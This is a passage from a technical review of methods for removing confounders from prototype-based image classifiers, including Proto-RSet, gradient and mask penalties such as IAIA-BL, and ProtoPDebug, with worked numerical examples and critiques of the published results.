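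The researchers had segmentation masks that showed where the coloured patches were, so they could select the prototypes automatically. They suggest that a person could select them by hand, because the network uses so few. Their paper reports 119 prototypes before the edit in one place and 113 in another, with 75 left afterwards.

The same edit had a very different effect on the hip X-rays. After the researchers disabled the 20 fracture prototypes that activated only on the emergency-room view, the network scored both classes zero for roughly half of the images with that view. This amounts to abstaining, so the edit produced no confident errors on these images. But patients imaged with this view are the most likely to have a broken hip, and the network no longer gave a prediction for many of them.

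The result is not enough to support Nauta and colleagues' conclusion that the network had based some of its decisions solely on the view, because a prototype can be specific to one view and still represent the bone. Their ankle network had one prototype for the joint seen from the front and another for the same joint seen from the side, and they considered both medically sensible. Some of the 20 hip prototypes may likewise have shown real signs of a fracture from an angle that only this view provides. Disabling them would then have removed good evidence along with the shortcut. The scores would have been zero whether or not the disabled prototypes showed real signs of a fracture.

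Nauta and colleagues left refitting for future work. They also suggested letting a person disable prototypes early in training, so that the network could adapt. Fobbe (2023) tried refitting in *Look at this, not that!*, a master's thesis at the same university. Once she knew which prototypes corresponded to shortcuts, she reset and retrained PIP-Net's classification layer, which reduced the network's reliance on medically irrelevant features. The same strategy failed to make the network focus on medically relevant regions. A likely explanation is that retraining the final layer can make the network ignore existing prototypes but cannot add new ones.

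In both of these data sets, the researchers could tell from the pictures or from masks which prototypes to disable, but judging prototypes in brain scans takes an expert. In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) adapted PIP-Net to three-dimensional MRI scans and trained five networks on different splits of 550 scans, 243 of them from people with Alzheimer's disease. Two radiologists rated all 35 of the networks' prototypes on a six-point scale. Among other things, they judged whether a prototype for Alzheimer's showed an abnormal pattern and a prototype for "healthy" showed none. Both radiologists reported dilated ventricles, a sign of the disease, in one "healthy" prototype.

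About a tenth of the prototypes failed this test, and the researchers disabled them. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two groups, stayed at 82%. Sensitivity to the disease fell from 76% to 74%, well within the variation among the five networks. Deferring to the radiologists therefore did little harm, but the change was small, with less than one prototype removed per network on average. The test scans came from the same collection as the training scans, so the experiment gives no evidence that the edited networks would do better on scans from elsewhere.

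The radiologists also criticized the locations of the "healthy" prototypes. Only 54% were in brain regions that Alzheimer's typically affects, compared with 87% of the prototypes for the disease. De Santi and colleagues suspect that this is due to PIP-Net's design, which requires positive evidence for every class. Because "healthy" is an absence of abnormalities, the network has to find something to represent it. Disabling such prototypes would leave the class without any positive evidence.

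Geerdink (2025), a co-author of the hip study, noted that nobody had built a user interface to connect PIP-Net with clinical work. Clinicians therefore had no practical way to make these edits themselves. Geerdink describes a software prototype for hip fractures meant to fill this gap.

### Proto-RSet: computing all good final layers in advance

Zeroing is fast but may damage the network. Refitting can limit the damage, but it takes longer and must be repeated after every correction. Proto-RSet, the method of Donnelly and colleagues, does most of its computation before the user makes any request. It approximates the set of all final layers that perform nearly as well as the best one, then searches that set for a layer that satisfies each request.

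The idea comes from the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often do about equally well on the same task. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is below a chosen limit. For complete ProtoPNets, this set is far too large and irregular to compute, because the backbone alone has millions of parameters. Proto-RSet therefore takes one trained network as a reference and fixes its backbone and prototypes. Each training image is then represented by a list of prototype activations, and only the weights of the final layer can vary.

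Donnelly and colleagues also restrict those weights so that a prototype contributes only to the score of its own class. Its weights to all other classes are 0, which excludes negative reasoning and leaves one weight per prototype. An optimiser then solves a convex problem to find the weights w* with the lowest loss, which is cross-entropy plus a small penalty on large weights.

In most of their experiments, the researchers accepted any final layer whose loss was at most 1.1 times the lowest achievable loss. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.30, the limit would be 0.33, so edits could raise the loss by at most 0.03.

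Checking the exact loss of every possible combination of weights is impossible, so Proto-RSet approximates the loss near its minimum by a quadratic function:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

This is a second-order Taylor expansion. It has no first-order term because the slope is zero at the minimum. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. For two prototypes i and j of the same class, its entry is, apart from the small penalty, an average over the training images:

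Hᵢⱼ = average of aᵢ · aⱼ · p · (1 − p)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations and p is the probability the network assigns to their class. The entry is large if the two prototypes tend to activate strongly on the same images and the network's predictions for those images are uncertain. For prototypes of different classes, the entry is the average of −aᵢ · aⱼ · p · p′, where p and p′ are the probabilities of the two classes.

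All the weights that stay within the budget satisfy

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − loss(w*)

where θ is the limit. The solutions form an ellipsoid centred on w*, an ellipse if there are only two prototypes. It extends far in directions in which the weights can change without much effect on the loss and is narrow in the others.

Restricting the final layer to one weight per prototype makes H small enough to handle. A network with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes has 400,000 weights in an unrestricted final layer, so H would have 160 billion entries. With one weight per prototype, H has 4 million. Donnelly and colleagues report that the two matrices need 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes of memory, but these figures appear to count bits as bytes. At 32 bits per entry, the matrices need about 640 gigabytes and 16 megabytes. The larger matrix would still be impractical to store, and the researchers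 give a way to sample unrestricted final layers without storing it.

### Removing a prototype

A final layer doesn't use prototype j if that prototype's weight is 0. The weights that satisfy this condition form a hyperplane, and Proto-RSet computes where it intersects the ellipsoid. The intersection is an ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, so the user can remove another prototype in the same way. If the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid, every final layer without the prototype exceeds the limit, and the software reports that it cannot remove the prototype.

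The smallest increase in the approximate loss that removing prototype j can cause is

added loss = (wⱼ*)² / (2 · [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ)

where [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. The software allows the removal if this number fits within the budget.

Whether a prototype can be removed within the budget can depend on how much it activates on the same images as another prototype of its class. In an example with two such prototypes and illustrative numbers, both weights are 1 at the minimum, both diagonal entries of H are 0.10, and the budget is 0.03. The off-diagonal entry, which reflects the overlap in activation, is 0.08 in one version and 0.02 in the other.

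| | Off-diagonal entry 0.08 | Off-diagonal entry 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss if the first weight becomes 0 and the second stays at 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Best value of the second weight after the removal | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Added loss with this best value | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| Decision | allowed | refused |

Setting the first prototype's weight to zero without adjusting the second's would exceed the budget in both versions. When the overlap is large, raising the second prototype's weight to 1.8 replaces most of the first one's contribution, so the loss barely changes. When the overlap is small, no weight on the second prototype can replace that contribution.

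The same compensation occurs in real networks. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype from a network that recognises least auklets, the weight of another prototype for that species rose from 5.0 to 9.0. In a second example, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of a neighbour that looked fairly different.

Such compensation can mislead someone trying to remove a confounder, because a small increase in loss doesn't show that the concept has gone. Two prototypes that both respond to the blue square activate on the same photographs, so they overlap strongly, and removing either one raises the loss only slightly because the other takes over. With an off-diagonal entry of 0.08, the network in the table would keep its low loss but still depend on the square, through a prototype whose weight has almost doubled. If the user then names the second prototype too, both weights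 must be 0, the added loss is 0.18, and the software rejects the request. A rejection may therefore mean that the user has reached the last prototype that carries the concept.

### Requiring prototypes and adding new ones

A user can also influence which prototypes replace the removed ones. Proto-RSet lets the user require that a prototype have at least a certain weight, for example because it shows a part of the bird that a birdwatcher would look for. The condition wⱼ ≥ α keeps only the part of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane. That part is not an ellipsoid, so the simple method for removals no longer works. The software therefore applies these requirements only after all the removals. It searches for the weights that meet all the requirements with the lowest approximate loss, which is a convex quadratic problem with a single minimum value. If that minimum loss exceeds the limit, no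 final layer in the approximate set meets the requirements.

A third operation samples alternative weights at random. The software picks a direction, moves from the centre of the ellipsoid towards its surface and stops somewhere on the way. How far it can go depends on the direction. In the two-prototype case with an off-diagonal entry of 0.08, it can raise one weight and lower the other by up to 1.22 each, but raise both by only 0.41 each. Browsing these samples gives the user a sense of which changes are compatible with the data.

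All of these operations choose among prototypes that the network already has. If a user has ruled out so many that no acceptable final layer is left, Proto-RSet can add new ones. It picks random training images, takes one random patch vector from each and uses these vectors as the new prototypes. It then recomputes the ellipsoid for the enlarged set and reapplies all the user's earlier decisions. The backbone does not change, so this takes far less time than training a new network. But a random patch is as likely to show background as anything else in the image, so someone has to inspect the new prototypes too.

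### Tests with random removals

Donnelly and colleagues tested removal on three collections of photographs, of bird species, car models and dog breeds, with six backbones for each. For each of the 18 combinations, they ran a 72-hour search for a good reference network on a graphics processor and then computed its Proto-RSet, which took less than 20 minutes. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes one at a time, stopping early if the software could remove no more.

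Accuracy on the test images stayed level or rose slightly in all 18 cases, and the removed weights were 0, as guaranteed. Each removal took at most a few seconds. Refitting the final layer could take orders of magnitude longer, which matters if someone needs the result to decide what to do next.

The paper is less clear about how well the simpler edits preserved accuracy. According to its text, accuracy fell with every competing method except hard removal, but according to the caption of the corresponding figure, only the penalised refit had accuracy comparable to Proto-RSet's. Both methods plausibly preserved accuracy. Hard removal minimises the actual loss without the unwanted prototypes, and Proto-RSet approximates the same calculation, so their accuracy should be similar. The penalised refit lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers applied it to the prototypes that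 users had removed in the study with coloured squares, compared with 0.5 for Proto-RSet and 6.4 for plain zeroing. In the same comparison, ProtoPDebug needed about fifty times as much computing time as Proto-RSet.

Proto-RSet's main advantage over hard removal is speed. A user of hard removal could get a similar warning by comparing the refitted loss with the limit, but would have to wait for each refit.

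Random removals are an easy test in one respect, because few classes lose more than one or two prototypes. The reference networks had 8 to 16 prototypes per class, so 100 removals from a network for 200 bird species affect at most about 6% of its prototypes. A confounder may occupy several prototypes of the same class, and the network may rely mostly on those to recognize the class. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so a network that had shifted its dependence on the sky from one prototype to another would have kept its test accuracy too.

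The researchers also tested requiring up to 100 random prototypes to have more than the average weight. Accuracy again held steady with Proto-RSet, but it fell sharply when they only raised the weights or when they refitted the final layer with a reward for keeping those weights high.

### The skin-lesion case and the meaning of a refusal

Donnelly and colleagues also used Proto-RSet on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven benign and malignant categories. The network had only 21 prototypes. The researchers, who were not acting as medical experts, judged that ten of the prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another one.

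The researchers could remove nine of the ten prototypes they targeted. This left the network with 12 prototypes, and its test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. For the tenth, which seemed confounded, the software reported that no final layer without it stayed within the loss limit. To check this, the researchers deleted that prototype by hand, computed a new Proto-RSet from the altered network and repeated the other nine removals. Test accuracy fell to 57.9%.

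The software had correctly predicted a large loss when it refused the removal. However, the 57.9% figure is for a network with all ten prototypes removed, so it does not show how much accuracy would be lost by removing only the tenth. Each removal uses up part of the total loss the software allows, so which prototype it refuses to remove can depend on the order of the requests.

Donnelly and colleagues present the refusal as protection against an unreasonable request, which fits a prototype that looks irrelevant to a layperson but captures something real. However, a refusal can also occur because the network depends on a true confounder. If the test images contain the same confounder as the training images, a network that stops using it must lose test accuracy, and the loss measures how much the network depended on it. For example, the skin-lesion PIP-Net of Nauta and colleagues owed part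 of its high test accuracy to the coloured patches. A user who takes a refusal as proof that a prototype is legitimate could leave such a network uncorrected. Distinguishing the two cases requires images without the suspected confounder, or a dermatologist's judgement.

In this case, the researchers resolved the conflict by sampling 25 new prototypes, 9 of which focused mainly on the background. After they removed these 9 and all ten of the original targets, 27 prototypes remained, and the network matched the original's 70.4% accuracy. The tenth prototype had been indispensable only because the other 20 couldn't replace it. More generally, a refusal applies to one backbone and one list of prototypes, and a different network might do without the concept without losing accuracy. *Many Ways to be Right* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the study of Rashomon sets to concept-based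 neural networks, starting from the same observation that models with identical performance can rely on different features.

### The limits of the guarantee

In their abstract, Donnelly and colleagues promise that edited networks keep their performance "with respect to the training set". Even this holds only approximately, because the ellipsoid comes from a quadratic curve fitted at w*, and the fit gets worse further away. Setting a large weight to 0 moves the weights far from w*, so the actual loss can exceed the limit even when the approximate loss does not. Test accuracy stayed steady after 100 removals, which suggests that this error was small in those networks, but the removed prototypes were not chosen for their importance.

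The reliance on training loss is a greater difficulty. If every auklet in the training set has a blue square, ignoring the square raises the training loss, so the limit can rule out the final layer that would do best on clean photographs. In their study with coloured squares, Donnelly and colleagues raised the limit from 1.1 to 1.2 times the minimum because training loss had become a less accurate indicator of performance. A higher limit permits more removals but also allows worse networks, and the method provides no way to choose the limit when the confounder's strength is unknown.

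The guarantee that removed prototypes stay removed is exact, but it covers only the prototypes that the user names. In that study, one otherwise thorough participant overlooked seven square prototypes. All seven remained in the edited network, where their weights could increase. Naming them would have removed them too, provided that the rest of the network could work without them.

Because the backbone stays fixed, it still represents the squares as clearly as before. No new square prototype can form unless someone retrains the backbone or the prototypes. But hospitals and other users do update their classifiers when new data arrive, and a weight of 0 in the old final layer does not stop the next round of training from learning the square again.

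## Penalising activation outside annotated pixels

A penalty in the training loss keeps working while the backbone and the prototypes change, unlike a weight of 0 in the final layer. One such penalty uses the network's explanations to correct it. During training, the software computes which pixels the network relies on, compares them with the pixels a person considers relevant, and adds the mismatch to the loss. Gradient descent then reduces the network's reliance on the irrelevant pixels. This works only if the explanation accurately describes what the network does. Otherwise, training could improve the explanations without changing the decisions.

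### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied this idea to ordinary neural networks. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · Σ [(1 − m) · g]² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

The first sum runs over all pixels of all training images. For each pixel, m is 1 if the pixel is relevant and 0 if a person has marked it as irrelevant (the paper, equivalently, uses 1 for irrelevant pixels), and g is the gradient, with respect to that pixel, of the summed logarithms of all class probabilities. Relevant pixels and unannotated images add nothing to the middle term. On an irrelevant pixel, the penalty grows with the square of the gradient. The last term is the usual penalty on large network weights θ.

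The loss does not reward large gradients on relevant pixels. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding them because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be, and in many models they should be small for images far from the boundary between two classes.

In one test, the researchers added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached when trained on digits without squares.

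Developers usually choose a factor such as λ₁ by measuring accuracy on validation images. That can fail here, because the validation images often contain the same confounder and so favour a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ made the cross-entropy negligible, and the network did no better than guessing.

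### From input gradients to prototype activations

A ProtoPNet already computes a map of where each prototype activates, so a penalty can act on that map directly. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) developed such a penalty for mammograms in *IAIA-BL*. The task was to classify the margin, or edge, of a breast mass, which helps radiologists judge whether the mass is cancerous. A margin can be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with fine spikes radiating outwards). They developed the penalty after a plain ProtoPNet reached high validation accuracy but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue.

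For each annotated training image, IAIA-BL adds this penalty to the ProtoPNet loss:

penalty = λ · ( Σ over prototypes of the image's class ‖(1 − m) ⊙ A‖ + Σ over all other prototypes ‖A‖ )

Here, A is the prototype's activation map, and m is again a mask with 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The loss therefore penalises a prototype of the correct class only for activation outside the relevant area, and a prototype of any other class for activation anywhere in the image. Barnett and colleagues added the second sum so that each prototype would represent something that distinguishes its class.

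In this example, a radiologist has circled the most prominent spikes of a spiculated mass in a training image and traced the rest of the margin. To keep the arithmetic short, the image has only four patches, two on the marked margin and two on healthy tissue, and the calculation leaves out the factor λ and the enlargement of the map. The activations are illustrative.

| Prototype | Activations on the margin | Activations on healthy tissue | Penalty |
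|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated: shows spikes | 4.0 and 3.0 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Spiculated: shows healthy tissue | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.0 and 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Circumscribed: shows a smooth edge | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 1.0 |

The first prototype's strong activations add nothing to the penalty because they lie on the marked margin. The second prototype accounts for most of the total, and training can reduce its share by changing the prototype or the backbone. A prototype that activated nowhere would also have almost no penalty, so the pressure to activate on the spikes instead comes from the rest of the loss. The clustering term is still lower when patches are close to a prototype of the correct class, and only patches on the margin can lower it without adding to the penalty.

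In the published formula, the two sums are on different scales. The first uses maps enlarged to the 224-by-224-pixel image, while the second uses the original 14-by-14 grid. Enlarging the maps turns each cell into 256 pixels, which multiplies the norm by up to 16. The formula therefore penalises misplaced activation by a prototype of the correct class much more than equal activation by a prototype of another class.

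IAIA-BL also differs from the gradient penalty in using activation maps, which show only which grid cell matches the prototype, whereas input gradients show whether small changes to a pixel affect the output. A cell's receptive field extends well beyond the cell itself, so a network could in principle satisfy the IAIA-BL penalty with a prototype that activates on the margin but still depends on tissue some distance away.

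### Activation precision

To measure whether the penalty had worked, Barnett and colleagues defined activation precision, the share of a prototype's strongest activation that falls on relevant pixels. The software enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, selects the top 5% of pixels and counts how many lie inside the mask:

activation precision = Σ m·t / Σ t

Here t is 1 for a pixel in the top 5% and 0 otherwise. The calculation covers only prototypes of the image's own class and averages over images and prototypes. It does not measure how much of the relevant area the prototype covers, because a prototype for spikes may correctly respond to only one stretch of the margin.

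Bontempelli and colleagues use a version that also weights each pixel by its activation a:

weighted activation precision = Σ m·t·a / Σ t·a

Suppose 60 of the 100 strongest pixels lie inside the mask with an activation of 4, and 40 lie outside with an activation of 1. The simple version gives 0.60 and the weighted one gives 240/280, or 0.86. If the two activations are swapped, the simple version still gives 0.60 but the weighted one falls to 0.27, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Bontempelli and colleagues switched to the weighted version because the simple one undervalues a correction that moves most of the activation onto the relevant area but leaves some weakly activated pixels outside.

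Scores also depend on the size of the mask. A map placed at random would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the mask covers. A perfect simple score is impossible if the mask covers less than 5% of the image. For example, if the mask is a thin margin covering 3% of the pixels, the highest possible simple score is 0.6.

### The mammography study

Barnett and colleagues started with 1,136 mammograms from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. They excluded images with two types of margin, one because it was rare and the other because it gives little information about malignancy. Of the remaining 516 images, they kept 78 for testing and trained the final network on the other 438.

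Radiologists drew a rectangle around the mass in every image, and the penalty used these rectangles as coarse masks. They also drew fine annotations on only 30 images, which the paper emphasises were enough. Each training step combined 75 images that had only the rectangle with 10 that had fine annotations. The study therefore shows that a few detailed masks can supplement many rough ones, but it doesn't show that 30 detailed masks are sufficient on their own.

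The table compares IAIA-BL with a plain ProtoPNet and a VGG-16 network. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random image of the right class a higher score than a random image of another class, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The VGG-16 has no prototypes, so the researchers computed its precision from heatmaps drawn with Grad-CAM, a standard method for ordinary networks. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

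| Network | AUROC for margin type | Activation precision, whole mass | Activation precision, marked margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.94 (0.92–0.97) | 0.41 (0.39–0.45) |
| Plain ProtoPNet | 0.911 (0.848–0.974) | 0.51 (0.34–0.68) | 0.24 (0.17–0.31) |
| VGG-16 | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | 0.45 (0.37–0.54) | 0.21 (0.05–0.43) |

About half of the plain ProtoPNet's strongest activation lay outside the mass, compared with 6% for IAIA-BL. The improvement is strikingly large, even though some was to be expected because the penalty trains the network for almost exactly what activation precision measures.

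The higher AUROC is weaker evidence for the penalty because the intervals overlap widely and IAIA-BL also replaced max-pooling with the average of the nine most activated patches out of 196. Barnett and colleagues credit the pooling change for the improvement over ProtoPNet, and their tuning experiments support that reading. Some networks without the penalty were among the best by AUROC, but they had lower activation precision than networks with λ = 0.001. Doubling λ to 0.002 reduced AUROC.

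The penalty changed where the prototypes activated but did not make the network noticeably more accurate on Duke's images. This is unsurprising if healthy tissue predicts the margin type equally well in Duke's training and test images, in which case any gain in accuracy would have to appear on images from other sources.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested IAIA-BL and ordinary networks on 425 mammograms from iCAD, a company that makes software for reading mammograms, and 104 from Emory University. Both kinds of model were worse at classifying margins on these collections than on Duke's. Malignancy prediction dropped less, and its confidence intervals overlapped across all sites. Activation stayed on the relevant parts of the mass at every site. A prototype can evidently activate in the right place and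 still support the wrong class, perhaps because differences in equipment and patients change how the margin looks.

### Why not crop the image?

One alternative to penalising activation outside the rectangle is to crop the image to it, which seems simpler. Barnett and colleagues tried this in preliminary work on a public collection of mammograms. Their classifier distinguished spiculated from other margins with an AUROC of 0.64 on the tightly cropped images and 0.80 on images with an extra 100 pixels on each side. They suspect the tight crops removed information about the margin, although some of the gain could also have come from confounders in the added tissue.

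A penalty removes no pixels, so the backbone can still process the surroundings, and annotation errors do less damage. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty to limit the effect of such errors. The trained network also needs no mask to classify a new image, whereas cropping requires finding the object first.

### A multi-scale successor

IAIA-BL's prototypes mostly stayed on the mass but often covered far more of it than the margin. Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) tried to make them more specific in *FPN-IAIA-BL*. Their network compares prototypes with feature grids at several resolutions, from 14 by 14 to 56 by 56 cells, and a developer chooses the resolution for each prototype. The second-finest level gave the most useful prototypes for margins.

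They also changed the penalty. IAIA-BL penalises a circumscribed prototype for any activation on an indistinct mass, even if part of that mass has a sharp edge. Barnett and colleagues show such a mass, and their network correctly matched its sharp side to circumscribed prototypes. For the newer penalty, a radiologist set separate coefficients for each pair of classes. According to the paper, a spiculated prototype that activates on a circumscribed mass is a worse error than the reverse. But the published coefficients penalise circumscribed prototypes inside the marked area of a spiculated mass and not spiculated prototypes inside that of a circumscribed mass, so either the text or the table appears to be wrong.

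Average AUROC fell to 0.88, from 0.95 for IAIA-BL, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger network being harder to train. They compare the activation maps by eye and do not report activation precision, so it is hard to judge whether the gain in detail justifies the lower AUROC. Their radiologists found the circumscribed and spiculated prototypes convincing, but the prototypes for indistinct margins often activated outside the mass despite the penalty. Soft boundaries also occur in healthy tissue, and this kind of penalty discourages such matches but cannot rule them out when other terms in the loss reward them.

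### The cost of masks

Each mask applies to only one image, so a mask that marks a blue square in the lower left corner of one auklet photograph does not locate a square in the upper right corner of the next. Bontempelli and colleagues consider this the main weakness of pixel-level correction. In their tests on birds with coloured squares, IAIA-BL performed worse than a network trained on clean photographs, even when every training image had a mask.

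Training on annotated images can generalise to the rest, because all images pass through the same backbone. Ross and colleagues studied how many annotations this takes, using tiny artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without annotations, the network always learned the corner rule. To make it switch, they had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. The same mask fitted every image because the corners don't move, so a confounder that changes position is likely to need more annotations.

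Annotating a full-sized data set takes a long time. CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs for each of its 200 bird species. If each mask took one minute, annotating all 6,000 photographs would take 100 hours, and each new photograph would need its own mask. Medical images also need an expert to annotate them.

Ross and colleagues also describe a method that needs no annotations. The method trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains a second network that has to rely on other pixels. On the digits with grey squares, a single repetition restored normal accuracy. Someone still has to judge which of the resulting networks relies on the right features, and in later repetitions some networks relied on the squares again.

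### Where masks have the advantage

Masks are most useful when the irrelevant area varies too much for a few examples to describe it. Healthy breast tissue, for instance, differs from patient to patient, so outlining the mass is easier than collecting examples of everything around it. A few examples are enough for something like a blue square, which looks much the same in every photograph.

A mask of the relevant area also rules out confounders that nobody has noticed yet. If the bird classifier of Bontempelli and colleagues had been trained with outlines of the birds, the penalty would have covered activation on the sea from the start, before the sea could appear as a new prototype after a round of corrections. CUB-200 already includes such outlines, so it needs no further annotation, but most data sets lack them.

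An object mask does not help against a confounder that lies on the object itself. A watermark printed across a bird's wing falls inside the mask, as do the compression traces that Hoffmann and colleagues added to whole photographs. A prototype of the correct class is therefore not penalised for responding to either one there.

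## Penalising activation on example patches

ProtoPDebug uses example patches instead of masks. A person selects patches of the unwanted concept in training images, and the loss penalises prototypes for activating on them. A cut-out of a blue square can represent blue squares in any position, so Bontempelli and colleagues count it as equivalent to several masks.

### The correction loop

The method starts with a trained ProtoPNet, its training images and two empty collections, one for forbidden patches and one for approved patches. Each round has three steps:

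1. A person inspects the most activated images of each prototype. If a highlighted area shows a confounder, its cut-out joins the forbidden patches. If it shows something especially useful, the cut-out joins the approved patches.
2. The backbone turns each cut-out into a feature vector, so that the network can compare it with the prototypes.
3. The software fine-tunes the network with two extra loss terms, one for each collection.

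The next round starts from the fine-tuned network. The loop ends when the person looks through all the prototypes and flags no confounder. It is not guaranteed to end, because fine-tuning can produce a prototype that shows a confounder no earlier prototype showed.

The person also decides whether to forbid a patch for one class or for all of them. A letter on an X-ray is irrelevant to every diagnosis, so it makes sense to forbid it for all classes, whereas snow should be forbidden for "wolf" but not for "winter".

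The paper defines the cut-out in two ways, which can give very different results. In the main text, it is the box that contains 95% of the prototype's activation, or several boxes if the activated areas are separate. In the appendix on the user study, the software keeps the pixels at or above the 95th percentile of activation, which are the top 5%. Suppose a prototype has an activation of 4.6 in one of the 49 grid cells and 0.1 in each of the others. That cell holds 49% of the total, so a cut-out with 95% of the activation would need 45 cells, almost the whole photograph. The top 5% of pixels would cover roughly the area of two or three cells, and only this smaller cut-out is useful as an example of a single concept.

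In the code that Bontempelli and colleagues published, the user types "y" to forbid a patch, "r" to remember it or "n" to move on, then crops the chosen patches by hand and saves them as image files. Cropping by hand lets a careful user correct a badly placed box, but it takes longer than the single click the paper describes.

A cut-out also lacks its original surroundings. Each grid cell has a large receptive field, so the vector for a blue square in a full photograph depends partly on the pixels around it. The backbone may therefore give the isolated square a somewhat different vector. The method works only if the two vectors are close enough that penalising activation on the cut-out also keeps prototypes away from the square's vector in the photograph.

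### The two losses

The forgetting loss penalises activation on forbidden patches:

forgetting = (1/v) · Σ over classes y of [ max act(p, f) ]

Here v is the number of classes. For each class, the maximum runs over all pairs (p, f), where p is a prototype of that class and f is a patch forbidden for it. A class without forbidden patches adds nothing.

The remembering loss rewards activation on approved patches:

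remembering = −(1/v) · Σ over classes y of [ min act(p, r) ]

The minimum runs over every pair of a prototype p of the class and a patch r approved for that class. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the lowest activation rises.

During fine-tuning, the optimiser minimises

loss = ProtoPNet loss + λf · forgetting + λr · remembering

where the ProtoPNet loss still consists of cross-entropy, clustering and separation, and the factors λf and λr set the strength of the new terms.

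### What the maximum and the minimum do

The forgetting loss uses only the largest activation in each class, so each training step acts on a single pair of prototype and forbidden patch per class. The activations below are illustrative values for two auklet prototypes and three forbidden patches.

| Prototype | Square on sea | Square on rock | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

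The forgetting loss for this class is 4.6, and its gradient moves prototype A away from the square on sea. The other five activations have no effect at first. Once A's activation on the square on sea falls below 2.4, the gradient moves A away from the square on rock instead, unless A's activation there has also fallen by then. The loss does not move prototype B until one of B's activations is the highest in the table.

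The optimiser lowers the highest activation first, and the loss for a class is small only if every pair of prototype and forbidden patch has a low activation. Adding examples widens the range of things the penalty covers but doesn't make the penalty stronger. A class with 50 forbidden patches has the same loss as a class with one if their highest activations are equal.

The minimum in the remembering loss also has a drawback. It requires every prototype of a class to activate on every approved patch of that class, so the loss can favour prototypes that blend different parts over prototypes that each match one part. Suppose a person approves a head patch and a wing patch whose vectors are a squared distance of 4 apart. If one prototype sits exactly on each patch, each has an activation of only 0.22 on the other patch, so the minimum is 0.22. If both prototypes move to the midpoint between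 the patches, all four activations are 0.69, so the loss is lower.

The other loss terms discourage such a merger, and the problem disappears if all approved patches for a class show the same part. Requiring only the best-matching prototype to activate on each approved patch would avoid the problem altogether.

### How the push fades with distance

For the forgetting loss, Bontempelli and colleagues set the constant ε in the activation formula to 10⁻⁸. This raises the highest possible activation to 18.4 but hardly changes activations at larger distances. In their test with coloured squares, λf was 100 and there were five classes, so the highest pair activation in each class had a weight of 100/5 = 20 in the loss.

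The push on the prototype is the gradient of this penalty. With ε left out, the gradient of the activation has the length

2 / (d · (d² + 1))

where d is the distance between the prototype and the forbidden patch. The last two columns of the table include the factor of 20.

| Squared distance d² | Activation | Added to the loss | Push on the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 92 | 396 |
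| 0.1 | 2.4 | 48 | 115 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 14 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The penalty falls by a factor of about 50 between the top and bottom rows, and the push by a factor of about 340. The vectors in these networks have 128 entries between 0 and 1, and two such vectors with random entries would be a squared distance of about 21 apart on average. Trained features are not random, but a squared distance of 10 is probably quite far from the forbidden patch.

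If a prototype is identical to a forbidden patch, so that the distance between them is exactly 0, the penalty does not push it away, because the activation is at its peak and the slope there is zero. The prototype would stay put until another loss term moved it slightly. This is unlikely to matter in practice, since even a tiny displacement produces a very large push.

The researchers used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients before each step, so the penalty's effect depends on how large its gradient is relative to those of the other loss terms. Suppose that the square appears in every auklet photograph, with the same vector as in the cut-out, and that auklets make up a fifth of the training images. An extra unit of activation on the square then lowers the average cross-entropy by at most 0.3, because it widens the gap between the scores by 1.5 on a fifth of the images. It also raises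 the penalty by 20. Both effects depend on the same activation, so the increase in the penalty outweighs the reduction in cross-entropy at any distance. The two would balance if λf were 1.5.

The clustering term's pull, by contrast, grows with distance. With the clustering weight of 0.5 used in the experiments, it balances the forgetting loss's push at a squared distance of about 14, where the activation is 0.07. Before the prototype gets that far, a patch of the bird's head or wing may well be closer to it than the square is, and the clustering term then pulls it towards that patch instead. The forgetting loss only pushes the prototype away from the square, so moving it to a better place depends on the ordinary ProtoPNet terms.

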